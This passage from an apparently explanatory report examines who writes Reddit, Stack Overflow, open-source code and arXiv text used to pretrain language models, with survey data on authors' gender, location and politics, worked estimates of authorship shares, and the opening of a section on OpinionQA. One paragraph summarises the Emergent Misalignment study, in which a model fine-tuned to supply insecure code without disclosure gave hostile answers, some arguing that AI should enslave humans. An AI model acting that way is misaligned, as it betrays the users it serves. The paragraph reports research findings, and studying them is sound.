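A community scores higher when its commenters overlap more with those of right-wing communities. The method doesn't account for what people say, so someone who comments in a conservative forum to argue still increases the overlap between that forum and their own community.

Reddit became much more polarised around the 2016 US election. Waller and Anderson attribute this mainly to new users, since few existing users moved towards the extremes. They found that the increase came entirely from changes in right-wing activity. The political lean of a Reddit archive therefore depends on which years and subreddits it covers.

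Political opponents also reply to each other on Reddit. *No echo in the chambers of political interactions on Reddit* (De Francisci Morales, Monti and Starnini, 2021) examined replies between supporters of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on r/politics in 2016 and found more replies between the two groups than random pairing would produce. A dataset that leaves out political forums will still contain political talk. *Political Discussion is Abundant in Non-political Subreddits (and Less Toxic)* (Rajadesingan, Budak and Resnick, 2021) estimated that nearly half of Reddit's political talk takes place in communities where less than a quarter of the content is political.

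An average across all of Reddit may not match the views of anyone who writes there. Suppose one community writes 3 million tokens about gun control, 90 percent of them in favour, and another writes 1 million, 10 percent in favour. Their combined text is 70 percent in favour, although neither community is close to that figure. A base model trained on both would usually produce one side's argument or the other's, not a compromise, even when the prompt gives no clue about the writer.

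### Influence per token

Of the five sources, Reddit is the one where people routinely argue about morals and politics, so a Reddit token should on average reveal more about its author's values than a token from code or a physics paper. Reddit's management told investors that its conversations are "like oil for the modern internet" and that AI models rely on them. Reddit has reason to exaggerate because it sells access to those conversations, but its claim is more plausible for opinions than for facts, which a model can learn from many other places.

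A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose Reddit makes up 3 percent of a training mixture and a tenth of its text argues about morals or politics, compared with a hundredth of everything else. Then

Reddit's share of such argument = (0.03 × 0.10) ÷ (0.03 × 0.10 + 0.97 × 0.01) ≈ 24%

The 3 percent matches Reddit's share of Dolma, but the other two figures are guesses, and nobody appears to have measured them for a whole training mixture. If arguments were only twice as common on Reddit as elsewhere, Reddit would supply about 6 percent of them. Opposing arguments also partly cancel out, so even a large share may not move a model's default answer far towards what most Redditors think.

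Newer mixtures may contain much less of this material. The only separate Reddit data in Olmo 3's mixtures is the set of rewritten academic questions, though unedited threads can still enter through web crawls.

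## Who writes Stack Overflow answers, open-source code and arXiv papers

Code and scientific papers reveal less about their authors' beliefs than Reddit arguments do. But code makes up so much of recent training mixtures that even a slight trace of its authors' outlook could matter.

### Stack Overflow

Anyone with an account can answer programming questions on Stack Overflow and earn reputation points from other users' votes. The company surveys developers every year, and its *2025 Developer Survey* (2025) drew 49,009 responses from 177 countries. The table compares some countries' shares of respondents with their approximate shares of the world's population. China wasn't among the ten countries with the most responses in 2025, so its figure comes from the 2022 survey.

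| Country | Share of respondents | Share of world population | Overrepresentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 8.6% | 1.0% | 8.4 |
| United Kingdom | 5.8% | 0.8% | 6.9 |
| United States | 20.4% | 4.2% | 4.9 |
| India | 7.2% | 17.8% | 0.4 |
| China (2022) | 0.9% | 17.7% | 0.05 |

China has many programmers, but they are nearly absent from Stack Overflow, largely because its main site requires English and they have question-and-answer sites of their own.

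Stack Overflow (2025) recruited most of its survey respondents through messages on its own site, blog posts, newsletters and banner adverts, and warns that heavy users were more likely to notice these. The survey is therefore a poor guide to programmers in general, but a better one to the people who write answers, since they tend to be heavy users.

In Stack Overflow's 2022 survey, 69 percent of respondents were under 35 and 70 percent had a degree. That year, the last before the survey dropped its question about gender, 92 percent identified as men, 5 percent as women and 2 percent as non-binary or gender non-conforming. Among respondents still learning to code, 8 percent were women. Women's share of all respondents was about a tenth of their share of the world's population, while their share of Wikipedia's editors was about three tenths of it.

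Stack Overflow's own analysts have wondered whether its survey misses women. In *Women in the 2016 Stack Overflow Survey*, Silge (2017) reported that women were 5.8 percent of respondents, fewer than the data team had expected.

Surveys that recruit in other ways give mixed results. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, advertises its survey outside its own channels and then adjusts the results. For the 2025 survey, it multiplied its customers' share of responses by 0.9 because they are more willing to take part (JetBrains, 2025). It also adjusted for country, employment and programming language (JetBrains, *State of Developer Ecosystem Report*, 2025). But in an earlier round, 91 percent of respondents were men, almost the same share as in Stack Overflow's survey (DevClass, *JetBrains survey*).

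A survey's subject also seems to affect the share of women who respond. State of JavaScript, an annual survey about one programming language, had 39,471 respondents in 2022, of whom only 7 percent were women, non-binary or gender non-conforming, according to its organiser's *A look at gender demographics in the developer community* (2022). The same group later ran State of Devs, which asked about health, pay and discrimination. Women made up 15 percent of that survey's 8,717 respondents, compared with 6 percent in the group's previous surveys, according to CSS-Tricks' *What I took from the State of Dev 2025 survey*. Developer Nation, which recruits through partner communities in several languages, has reported that 77.1 percent of its respondents were men.

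Estimates of the share of men range from 77 to 92 percent. The surveys are too large for sampling error to explain that gap, but they reach different people. Developer Nation's figure is probably more accurate for everyone who programs, including students and hobbyists, and Stack Overflow's for the people who write its answers. Recruitment also affects the country figures. State of JS's *Demographics* (2025) lists nearly seven Americans for every Indian, while Stack Overflow's survey that year had fewer than three.

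None of these surveys measures how much text their respondents write. Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues analyzed 3.5 million questions and 6.9 million answers from Stack Overflow in *Analysis of the Reputation System and User Contributions on a Question Answering Website* (2013). Low-reputation users asked most of the questions, and users with very high reputations were the main source of answers, especially good ones. The most prolific of them, the British engineer Jon Skeet, has written about 35,000 answers, roughly one in every thousand on the site.

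Men probably write an even larger share of the answers than the survey suggests. In *Gender Differences in Participation and Reward on Stack Overflow* (2019), May, Wachs and Hannák found that the average woman had about half the reputation of the average man. Much of the difference arose because men wrote more answers and earned more points for each one, while women asked more questions. If the average woman wrote half as many answers as the average man, women would make up 5 percent of the headcount but write less than 3 percent of the answers. This is a rough estimate, because the researchers had to guess users' gender and reputation is only a rough measure of volume.

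Most of this text is now several years old. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) estimated that within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow fell by a quarter relative to similar sites in Russia and China, where access was limited. Stack Overflow's survey has also shrunk, to 30,903 responses (Stack Overflow, 2026). For a model trained on the whole archive, the 2022 survey therefore probably describes the authors better than the latest one does.

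### Open-source code

Most open-source code is on GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where people store and share software. GitHub counted more than 180 million developers in 2025. More than 36 million had joined in the previous year, over 5 million of them in India. But GitHub counts accounts, and many account holders never publish any code.

Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of public source code, makes it possible to count the people who write open-source code. Each time programmers save a set of changes, the version control system records a commit, which includes a name, an email address and the time. *Geographic Diversity in Public Code Contributions* (Rossi and Zacchiroli, 2022) analysed 2.2 billion commits by 43 million authors between 1971 and 2021. Stefano Zacchiroli is one of the archive's founders.

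The pair located authors by the country ending of their email address, their time zone, and how common their name is in different parts of the world. Each of these clues sometimes fails. Paris and Lagos share a time zone in winter, and a programmer in India may have the same name as an Indian programmer in California. Even so, it is clear that North Americans wrote most of the early code and that Europeans joined them later. *The Software Heritage Open Science Ecosystem* (2023) describes growing contributions since then from Central and South Asia, Russia, Africa and Latin America. In *The Geography of Open Source Software* (2022), Wachs and colleagues located more than half a million active GitHub contributors and similarly found that Asia, Latin America and Eastern Europe all had larger shares in 2021 than in 2010.

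### Guessing gender from names

Commits don't record gender, so researchers estimate it from first names. They take public records of how many women and men have each name and calculate

P(woman | name) = women with the name ÷ everyone with the name

A program then labels the author a woman if the result is above one cut-off, a man if it is below another, and unknown if it is in between. The country matters because Andrea is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's name in Germany. People who sign commits with a nickname are usually labelled unknown, and the method cannot identify non-binary authors.

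Gender is hardest to infer from East Asian names. A given name written in Chinese characters often indicates gender, but the Latin spelling may not. The character 伟 is usually part of a man's name and 薇 part of a woman's, but both are spelled "Wei". Santamaría and Mihaljević (2018) tested five commercial and free gender-inference services on 7,076 names of known gender and found that Asian names were the hardest to classify. Researchers can exclude authors with such names, which limits the results to everyone else, or include them and accept more errors.

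Errors don't cancel out when one group is small. If s is women's true share, m the fraction of women whom the program labels as men, and f the fraction of men whom it labels as women, then

estimated share = s × (1 − m) + (1 − s) × f

Suppose women are 5 percent of authors, and the program mislabels 10 percent of women but only 3 percent of men. The estimate would be 7.4 percent, nearly 50 percent too high, because there are so many more men that more of them are mislabeled.

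The estimates for open source should be read with this in mind. Two surveys gave the lowest and highest estimates. For its 2017 *Open Source Survey*, GitHub invited visitors to more than 3,800 open-source projects, and about 5,500 responded. The Linux Foundation, an industry body that supports open-source projects, surveyed contributors about diversity and inclusion in 2021. The estimates in Zacchiroli's *Gender Differences in Public Code Contributions* (2020) and his later study with Rossi, *Worldwide Gender Differences in Public Code Contributions* (2022), fall between those of the two surveys. Both studies inferred gender from names.

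| Evidence | What it counts | Women's share |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub visitors, 2017 | Survey respondents | 3% |
| Software Heritage, 50 years to 2019 | Commits | under 8% |
| Software Heritage, 2019 alone | Commits | 10% |
| Software Heritage, 1971–2021 | Authors | 8.1% |
| Software Heritage, 1971–2021 | Versions of software | 13.5% |
| Linux Foundation, 2021 | Survey respondents | 14% |

The Linux Foundation's figure may be so high because a survey about inclusion is likely to attract people who have felt excluded. Men mislabelled as women could account for part of the difference between GitHub's 3 percent and Software Heritage's 8.1 percent. Software Heritage also includes coursework and personal projects whose authors may never visit a large open-source project.

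The two Software Heritage estimates of how much women contribute are hard to reconcile. In Zacchiroli's first study, women wrote less than 8 percent of 1.6 billion commits. In the later study, they wrote 13.5 percent of 2.2 billion. For both to be right, women must have written about 28 percent of the 600 million added commits, but their share in 2019 was only 10 percent. The studies probably counted different things or handled unknown names differently, so a range of 8 to 14 percent is safer than either figure.

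*Including Everyone, Everywhere* (2020) found a shortage of women in GitHub projects in every region of the world. It measured gender diversity with the Blau index, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of men and women. An even split scores 0.5, and a group that is 8 percent women scores about 0.15. Asia and the Americas scored highest, but the link between region and gender was negligible, and Asia's score is the most vulnerable to errors in guessing gender from names.

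In open-source projects, as on Stack Overflow, a few people do much of the work. Avelino and colleagues (2016) studied 133 popular GitHub projects and found that in 65 percent of them, more than half of the files would have no main author if one or two particular developers left.

It is also becoming less clear that the named author wrote the code. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026) reports record numbers of commits as developers build software with AI agents. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that more than 40 percent of pull requests, or proposed changes to a project, began with an agent's draft in September 2026, up from 17 percent in March. If a developer commits an agent's work under their own name, a study of names will attribute that work to the developer. Code collected before 2023 contains little agent-drafted work, but developers of future models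 will have to decide whose writing such code represents.

### arXiv papers

Paul Ginsparg, an American physicist, started arXiv in 1991 so that researchers in high-energy physics could share papers before publication. The archive had about a million papers by the end of 2014 and two million by the end of 2021, and by late 2024 researchers were submitting around 24,000 a month. Computer science is now the largest field, with more than a third of new papers, but physicists and mathematicians wrote most of the older ones, so a model trained on the full archive learns from a different mix of scientists than one trained on recent papers.

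Nearly all arXiv authors have a university education, and most have a doctorate or are working towards one. arXiv generally requires newcomers to a field to get an endorsement from someone who has already published there, so it selects its authors more strictly than the other sources do.

A count by the US National Science Board of all science and engineering papers gives a rough idea of where researchers work. In 2022, authors in China wrote 27 percent of the papers and authors in the United States wrote 14 percent. Relative to population, China is overrepresented by a factor of about 1.5 and the United States by about 3.3. The shares on arXiv will differ because it has relatively few papers in medicine and biology. But the contrast with Stack Overflow is large enough to hold anyway, since Chinese authors write almost none of the answers there despite being the largest national group among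 writers of scientific papers.

Few researchers in arXiv's main fields are women. In *Historical Comparison of Gender Inequality in Scientific Careers Across Countries and Disciplines*, Huang, Gates and colleagues (2020) reconstructed the publishing careers of more than 1.5 million scientists whose last paper appeared by 2010. About 15 percent of authors in mathematics, physics and computer science were women. Across all the disciplines studied, men published an average of 13.2 papers over a career and women 9.6, mainly because women's careers were shorter. If the same averages held in these three fields, women would account for about 11 percent of authorships.

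Women's shares have risen slowly since then. Holman, Stuart-Fox and Hauser (2018) used data from arXiv itself and the medical database PubMed, and projected that physics would take 258 years to reach gender parity at the current rate. That forecast is too long-range to take literally, but it shows how gradual the change had been. Both teams guessed gender from names, so their estimates are weakest for Chinese authors.

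Physics also shows that an author list can be a poor guide to who wrote a text. In 2015 two teams at the CERN particle laboratory published a joint measurement of the Higgs boson's mass in a paper with 5,154 authors. Of its 33 pages, 24 listed the authors and their institutions, and only a few people can have drafted the other nine. Counting authors would give that one paper more weight than a thousand papers by mathematicians working in small groups.

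### What programmers value

The annual developer surveys focus on tools and jobs and seldom ask about democracy or social impact. For *A New Digital Divide?*, Miklian and Hoelscher (2025) therefore surveyed 421 software developers in Silicon Valley and the wider Bay Area in mid-2024. About 52 percent called themselves left-leaning or liberal, 22 percent moderate and 14 percent conservative, and the rest declined to answer. The Bay Area votes heavily Democratic, so these developers may be no further left than their neighbours.

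Liberals and conservatives in the same survey agreed on much. Seventy-eight percent of all respondents thought technology could unintentionally undermine democratic ideals, and about four fifths of both liberals and conservatives reported ethical dilemmas at work. But over half of the centrists were neutral or unsure about whether technology affects democracy.

National evidence shows a milder lean. *Developers and Politics*, by the market research firm Evans Data, puts American developers from the firm's own panel at 42 percent Democratic and 27 percent Republican, with many independents. The political scientist Niels Selling, who studied American technology workers with Pontus Strimling, makes a stronger claim. In an interview for the Institute for Futures Studies' *Unique values among workers in tech*, he said that only employees in arts and entertainment were more liberal, and that no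 other sector was as hostile to established authority. He and Strimling attributed this to the profession rather than the companies.

Most people who write code don't live in the United States, and the American pattern holds only partly elsewhere. *Let that sink in* compares technology workers across countries using two large international surveys. The liberal cultural views of American technology workers tended to appear in other countries too, but their economic views and distrust of the establishment did not. A programmer in Poland or Brazil who supports gay marriage, as a Californian programmer might, therefore may not share the Californian's views on tax.

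Be'ery and Epstein provide the best evidence about broader values, because the European Social Survey samples whole populations and asks about Schwartz's values. They compared developers with everyone else using regressions of this form:

value = b × (is a developer) + country + survey year + (age, gender, education, income)

In *The High-Tech Elite?*, an early version of the study, Be'ery and Epstein (2023) found that technology workers put more weight than average on openness to change and self-enhancement, and less on conservation. These differences were largest among developers. Technology workers also cared more than average about universalism, which is concern for all people and for nature, but less about benevolence, which is concern for those close to them. In other elite occupations, universalism and benevolence differed from the average in the same direction.

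The published version, *The high-tech elite?* (2026), confirms the liberal outlook and the difference between developers and workers in other occupations. It also finds that technology workers who aren't developers resemble professionals and managers in general.

Adding the terms in brackets made the differences smaller in the early version, which suggests that developers' values partly reflect most of them being young, educated men. A sociologist studying whether programming attracts unusual people needs that correction, but the uncorrected difference is the relevant one for training data because a model learns from what actual developers write, whatever shaped their values.

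Measured attitudes can also depend on who asks and how. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 62 percent of respondents were favourable towards using AI tools in their work and 22 percent were unfavourable. Devographics' *State of Devs 2026* (2026) asked for an overall opinion of AI, and its counts work out at 50 percent positive and 39 percent negative. These results don't contradict each other, because a programmer can like a tool and dislike what it is doing to the profession, but either one alone would give a misleading picture of developers' views on AI.

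All this evidence concerns people who program for a living, not all of whom publish code. Older research has examined the motives of those who do. In *Why Hackers Do What They Do* (2005), Lakhani and Wolf asked 684 open-source contributors to choose up to three reasons for taking part. About 45 percent chose intellectual stimulation, and a third chose the belief that source code should be open. The anthropologist Gabriella Coleman spent years among developers of Debian, a free operating system, and described in *Coding Freedom* (2013) how they treat code as speech and restrictions on it as censorship. In earlier work she called the same community politically agnostic, because its members fiercely defended software freedom but resisted attaching it to any wider cause.

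### What scientists value

Most research on scientists' politics looks at party affiliation, and most of it is American. In a 2009 Pew survey of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, 55 percent were Democrats and 6 percent Republicans, compared with 35 and 23 percent of the public. When Pew included independents who leaned towards a party, 81 percent of the scientists were Democrats or leaned Democratic, and 12 percent were Republicans or leaned Republican.

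Political donations show the same lean. Kaurov, Cologna and colleagues, in *Trends in American Scientists' Political Donations and Implications for Trust in Science* (2022), found that scientists who donated to federal candidates gave overwhelmingly to Democrats, and that the imbalance had grown over the decades. Donors are more partisan than non-donors, so donations exaggerate how one-sided a profession is. Pew's survey avoids that problem, but many of the association's members work in medicine and biology, and the survey doesn't cover the Chinese and European researchers who write much of arXiv.

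No comparable survey covers arXiv's authors as a group. Its American authors probably lean strongly Democratic, and the politics of the rest are unknown.

### How little of this the text states

Stack Overflow's rules keep out most opinions. Users vote to close questions that call mainly for opinion, and editors routinely delete greetings and thanks. Scientific papers allow a little more opinion, mainly in position papers. In October 2025, arXiv stopped accepting position papers in computer science unless a journal or conference had already reviewed them, after AI made them easy to write and submissions surged.

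Programmers' values appear in a few peripheral parts of a software project. Comments and instructions sometimes include a joke, a complaint or a political slogan. In 2020 GitHub changed the default name for a project's primary version from "master" to "main" because "master" is associated with slavery, and many projects followed. The GNU General Public License, which requires anyone who distributes a modified program to share the source code, opens with a statement about users' freedom.

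Developers of training data may exclude some contributors' values when they select code by licence. The Stack, a large code dataset that the BigCode project released in 2022, included only code under permissive licences, which impose few conditions on reuse. BigCode did this to respect authors' terms, but it excluded programs under the General Public License, and with them many contributors who care most about software freedom. A survey of open-source contributors in general would therefore overstate how much of that conviction reached a model trained on the dataset.

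Technical writing can still show what its authors consider important. Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues annotated 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, sentence by sentence, for *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022). The justifications they found were mostly performance, generalisation, efficiency, novelty and quantitative evidence. Only 15 percent of the papers connected the work to a need in society, and 1 percent discussed possible harm. The sample predates the current interest in AI's risks and covers famous papers in one field. But the study shows that a reader or a model could learn priorities from papers that contain no moral argument.

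If technical authors influence a model's values through pretraining, habits like these are the most likely route. A model trained on millions of programming answers might learn to correct a mistaken premise before offering help. One trained on papers might learn to treat measured results as the natural way to settle disputes, even those that many people would settle by tradition or religious authority. Both habits could affect answers to a values questionnaire, and both would fit the survey evidence that developers put little weight on conservation. Hardly anyone has tested this. Aryabumi and colleagues used the right design in *To Code, or Not To Code?* (2024), training otherwise similar models with and without code, but they compared the models' reasoning, knowledge and writing quality, and did not test their values.

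Training on code after pretraining can change the values a model expresses. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied insecure code without mentioning the flaws. The model then gave hostile answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. Some answers included arguments that AI should enslave humans, although the training examples contained no such opinions. The examples did show an assistant betraying the person it was helping, which ordinary GitHub code does not, so the experiment can't show that a typical programmer's politics or priorities pass into a model in the same way.

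## What share of the training text each group wrote: a worked estimate

Men write most of the code, papers and encyclopedia articles in the heavily weighted sources, but these sources make up a small part of recent training mixtures. To find out how much they change the authorship of the whole text, we can multiply each source's mixture share by a group's contribution share in it and add up the results:

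group's share of the training text = Σ (mixture share of source × group's contribution share in source)

Suppose the invented home repair site made up a tenth of a mixture. If graduates wrote 60 percent of the site and 30 percent of everything else, they wrote 33 percent of the mixture (0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 30).

Now let M be the combined mixture share of the named sources, a the group's share of their text, and r its share of the rest. The sum becomes

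share = M × a + (1 − M) × r = r + M × (a − r)

The named sources add M × (a − r) points to a group's share. This number is small whenever M is small, however unusual the authors are. The home repair site adds 3 points to the graduates' share.

### Men's share of two mixtures

GitHub, Wikipedia, arXiv and Stack Exchange made up 13.5 percent of the training mixture in *LLaMA* (2023). GitHub code, arXiv and Wikipedia make up 7.8 percent of Olmo 3's. If men wrote 90 percent of the text from these sources and 70 percent of everything else, they would add 2.7 points to men's share of LLaMA's text (0.135 × 20) and 1.6 points to men's share of Olmo 3's (0.078 × 20).

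The 90 percent is a round figure that fits the surveys and name counts. The 70 percent is an assumption, because nobody has measured how much of the web men wrote. *AboutMe* doesn't estimate it, because few site owners state their gender and guessing it risks errors. Three quarters of the sites in its sample also belonged to organisations, whose pages may have several unnamed authors.

Upweighting accounts for most of the rise in men's share in Olmo 3. The three sources were only 1.7 percent of the pool, so without upweighting they would have added about 0.3 points instead of 1.6. In LLaMA, the weights lowered men's share by about 0.2 points. The four sources made up about 14.6 percent of its pool, more than their share of the mixture, because training covered only part of the GitHub data.

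### Replacing headcounts with contributions

The next table, which counts only men and women, replaces the round 90 percent with an estimate for each source.

| Source | Men's share by headcount | Men's share by contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 85% | 92% |
| Public code | 86.5% | 91.9% |
| Stack Exchange | 95% | 97% |
| arXiv | 85% | 89% |

Only the code figures come from a direct count of both authors and contributions. *Worldwide Gender Differences in Public Code Contributions* reports in its results that men were 86.5 percent of the authors whose gender the researchers could infer and made 91.9 percent of those authors' commits. The study's lay summary swaps the two figures for women, giving them 8.1 percent of authors and 13.5 percent of software versions. This error makes the study appear to contradict *Gender Differences in Public Code Contributions*, which puts men at 92.5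 percent of commits. In the results of both studies, women made about 8 percent of commits.

The researchers couldn't infer a gender for half of the commits. If men made only 80 percent of those, men's share of all commits would be 86 percent, and their share of Olmo 3's text would fall by 0.4 percentage points.

The Wikipedia row starts from the 2024 survey and assumes women still make about half as many edits each as men, as they did among the new editors Lam and colleagues studied. In that group, women made up a smaller share of the more active editors, falling to around 6 percent of those with more than about 500 edits. But the researchers knew the gender of only 2.8 percent of all editors. *A Taxonomy of Knowledge Gaps for Wikimedia Projects (Second Draft)* (2020) cites surveys of Arabic, English and Norwegian editors in which the gender gap was also smaller among people with fewer edits.

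Better sampling has changed the estimated size of Wikipedia's gender gap. *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (2026) reviews the later studies, including one that asked a representative sample of American adults whether they contribute, and finds none that contradicts the conclusion that contributors are mostly men. The exact figure hardly matters for recent mixtures. If men's share of Wikipedia were 10 points lower, their share of LLaMA's text would fall by 0.45 points and their share of Olmo 3's by 0.004 points.

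The Stack Exchange row uses Stack Overflow's 2022 survey and assumes that the average woman writes half as many answers as the average man. The arXiv row uses the career data on mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists. Counts based on names, like these, may miss some women. *Women's Representation in Mathematics Subfields* (2015) notes that women may be more likely than men to sign arXiv papers with initials.

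The table below shows men's share of all the text under different assumptions, with the points that the named sources add in brackets.

| Assumption | LLaMA | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Men wrote 90% of the named sources and 70% of the rest | 72.7% (+2.7) | 71.6% (+1.6) |
| Headcount shares for the named sources | 72.3% (+2.3) | 71.3% (+1.3) |
| Contribution shares for the named sources | 73.0% (+3.0) | 71.7% (+1.7) |
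| Men wrote all of the named sources | 74.1% (+4.1) | 72.3% (+2.3) |
| Men wrote 90% of the named sources and 50% of the rest | 55.4% (+5.4) | 53.1% (+3.1) |
| Men wrote 90% of the named sources and 80% of the rest | 81.4% (+1.4) | 80.8% (+0.8) |

Switching from headcount to contribution adds less than a point to the estimate of men's share of the text. Raising the guess for men's share among everyone else from 50 to 80 percent adds more than 25 points. So we know roughly how much the named sources add, but not men's share of the whole text.

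### Academic papers and selected web pages

Academic PDFs make up 13.6 percent of Olmo 3's mixture, nearly twice as much as the three named sources combined. If men wrote 85 percent of the PDFs and still wrote 70 percent of the remaining text, the PDFs would add 2.0 points, for a total rise of 3.6. If men wrote only 60 percent of the PDFs, the total rise would be 0.2 points.

The right figure depends on the PDFs' subjects. *Systematic comparison of gender inequality in scientific rankings across disciplines* (2025) reports that women had a minority of authorships in most fields between 1975 and 2020 and participated least in fields such as mathematics, physics, engineering and computer science. But in a range of fields from history to psychology, more papers were written only by women than only by men. Ettinger and colleagues sorted the PDFs into 24 topics, so a researcher could make a separate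 estimate for each topic and add them up.

Web pages matter even more because they are 76.1 percent of the mixture. If the quality filter favoured men's pages by only about 10 percent, men's share of the web pages would rise from 70 to 72 percent. That would add about as much to men's share of the total as all the code, arXiv papers and Wikipedia articles together. If the filter favoured men's pages by 50 percent, men's share of the web pages would rise from 70 to 78 percent, and their share of the whole text would rise by 5.9 points.

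Nobody has tested whether Olmo 3's filter, which looks for likeness to Reddit answers and chatbot text, favours men. *AboutMe* provides indirect evidence from an older filter that looked for likeness to Reddit-linked pages. Under a strict policy of keeping only the top 10 percent of all pages, that filter kept 34 percent of pages from software engineers' sites. When it dropped only the bottom 10 percent, it dropped 21 percent of pages from quilters' sites. Most software engineers are probably men, and most quilters are probably women. But one of the study's tests for English favoured sites whose owners called themselves "mummy", keeping 29 percent of their pages under the strict policy. A filter could therefore shift men's share in either direction, and even a small shift would rival the effect of the named sources.

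### Text without a human author

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 24 percent of crawlable web pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or revised, compared with almost none before 2022. Some of these pages have a human author who used a model for editing, and the figure is a share of pages, not tokens.

Developers also use models to generate training text. Trinity Large is an open-weight model from the American company Arcee AI. The data company DatologyAI prepared its training mix of 20 trillion tokens and generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text, according to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026). If all of the synthetic text went into the mix, machines wrote about two fifths of the mix. Most of the synthetic text came from rephrasing selected web pages.

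The formula needs a rule for machine-written text. Suppose men wrote 72 percent of the human-written part of a mixture like Trinity Large's. If we leave out the machine-written text, men's share is 72 percent. If we count it as text with no author, men wrote 43 percent of all tokens, women wrote 17 percent, and the remaining 40 percent has no author. We could also credit the machine-written text to the people whose pages the model rephrased. If men wrote 80 percent of those pages, men's share of all tokens would be 75 percent. Crediting the original writers makes sense for studying values only if their outlook remains after rephrasing.

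Machine-written text can also increase the heavily weighted sources' share of the human-written text. Visokay and colleagues found machine-written text on 27.5 percent of pages from the least-connected sites, which include small businesses and personal websites, but on 11.6 percent of pages from the most central ones. If 24 percent of Olmo 3's web text were machine-written and people wrote all the rest of its training text, the named sources would make up 9.5 percent of the human-written text instead of 7.8 percent, and would add 1.9 points to men's share instead of 1.6. Olmo 3's web data ends in December 2024, so its actual machine-written share is probably much lower, but developers who use newer crawls will face this problem.

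### Africa's share

The same calculation works for regions. *AboutMe* linked 6.5 million English-language websites to a country, and about 3.4 percent of them were in Africa. *Including Everyone, Everywhere* places 1 percent of its GitHub commit authors there. If Africans wrote 1 percent of all three named sources and 3.4 percent of the rest, they wrote about 3.2 percent of Olmo 3's text. Africa has roughly 19 percent of the world's population, so its overrepresentation (share of text divided by share of population) is about 0.17. The named sources account for little of this shortfall, since they lower Africa's share by only 0.2 percentage points.

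Even the direction of that small effect is uncertain. Among commits from time zones that Africa shares with Europe, Rossi and Zacchiroli attributed 22.7 percent to Africa using names and time zones, but 2.7 percent using email addresses. They suspect the method using names mistakes Europeans for Africans, since a name like Eric is more popular in Ghana than in France. But if Africans wrote 8 percent of the code instead of 1 percent, the named sources would raise Africa's share by 0.3 percentage points.

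A heavily weighted source can reduce an existing imbalance. Northern America has about half of the websites that *AboutMe* geolocated but only a third of the GitHub authors. On these figures, adding code makes a mixture slightly less North American.

### Counting only opinionated text

A token count gives a line of Python the same weight as a line about abortion. To estimate who wrote the opinions in a training set, we have to weight each source by how much opinion it contains:

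group's share of opinionated text = Σ (m × o × c) ÷ Σ (m × o)

Here m is a source's mixture share, o is the fraction of its tokens that express an opinion, and c is the group's share of those tokens. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) classified about 6 percent of sampled documents from Olmo 3's pretraining data as left- or right-leaning, after excluding code and mathematics. Suppose 6 percent of the tokens in Olmo 3's web pages and PDFs express opinions, but only 0.5 percent of those in its code, arXiv papers and Wikipedia articles. Code, arXiv and Wikipedia then supply less than 1 percent of the opinionated text and add about 0.1 percentage points to men's share of it, whereas they add 1.6 points to men's share of all text.

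For Reddit, the correction goes the other way. If moral and political argument were ten times as common on Reddit as elsewhere, the site would supply about 24 percent of that argument at 3 percent of a mixture. The Democratic share of Reddit's regular American news readers is 17 points higher than that of American adults. If these readers were typical of the people who write on Reddit, and the people who wrote everything else matched American adults, Reddit would raise the Democratic share by 0.5 points across all text and by about 4 points across moral and political argument. Neither condition is likely to hold exactly, but the example shows how a token count could understate Reddit's influence eightfold.

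Changing how much of the text each group wrote changes the opinions in it only to the extent that the groups disagree. If 60 percent of men's opinionated text on a policy favoured it and 50 percent of women's did, raising men's share of that text by 2.7 percentage points would raise support by only 0.27 points.

Several inputs to a serious estimate are missing. Ceron and colleagues measured the political leaning of individual documents, but nobody has published the fraction of each source's tokens in a full mixture that express opinions, including moral and religious ones. Researchers also don't know who writes the opinionated parts. Men may write a larger share of a site's political arguments than of its text overall if women stay silent more often, as they did in the experiment with private subreddits. Researchers could use a classifier to measure how much opinion each source of the Allen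 Institute's public data contains, but finding out who wrote it would be much harder.

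## Whose survey answers models resemble

Nobody has established who wrote the opinions in a training set, but researchers can ask the finished model survey questions and compare its answers with those of different groups. In Europe, the answers of commercial assistants tested in 2026 were closest to those of people who were educated, well-off and not very religious. Base models are better evidence of what pretraining does, but their results are harder to interpret, and the best-known result suggests the opposite.

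### From answers to a distance

Most of this research follows a method from *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023). The researchers built a dataset called OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in 15 Pew Research Center polls. Pew's data shows how 60 groups of Americans, such as Democrats or people aged 65 and over, answered each question. The researchers gave a model each question with the options labelled A, B, C and so on, and recorded the probability it assigned to each letter as the next token. To get the model's distribution of answers, they left out the option to refuse and rescaled the other probabilities to add up to 1.

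The options usually have an order, such as from "a great deal" to "not at all", so a near miss should count for less than a complete reversal. The researchers therefore used the 1-Wasserstein distance, the smallest amount of shifting between neighbouring options that turns one distribution into the other:

W = Σ |F₁(i) − F₂(i)|

similarity = 1 − W ÷ (N − 1)

Here F(i) is the share of answers at or before option i, and N is the number of options. A similarity of 1 is a perfect match. The final score is the average over all questions.

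Suppose a survey asks people on the invented home repair site how building rules should change. As before, 70 percent of graduates and 40 percent of non-graduates favour stricter rules.

| | Much stricter | Somewhat stricter | Somewhat looser | Much looser | Similarity to graduates | Similarity to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 1 | 0.77 |
| Others | 15% | 25% | 35% | 25% | 0.77 | 1 |
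| Model A | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Model B | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% | 0.77 | 0.70 |

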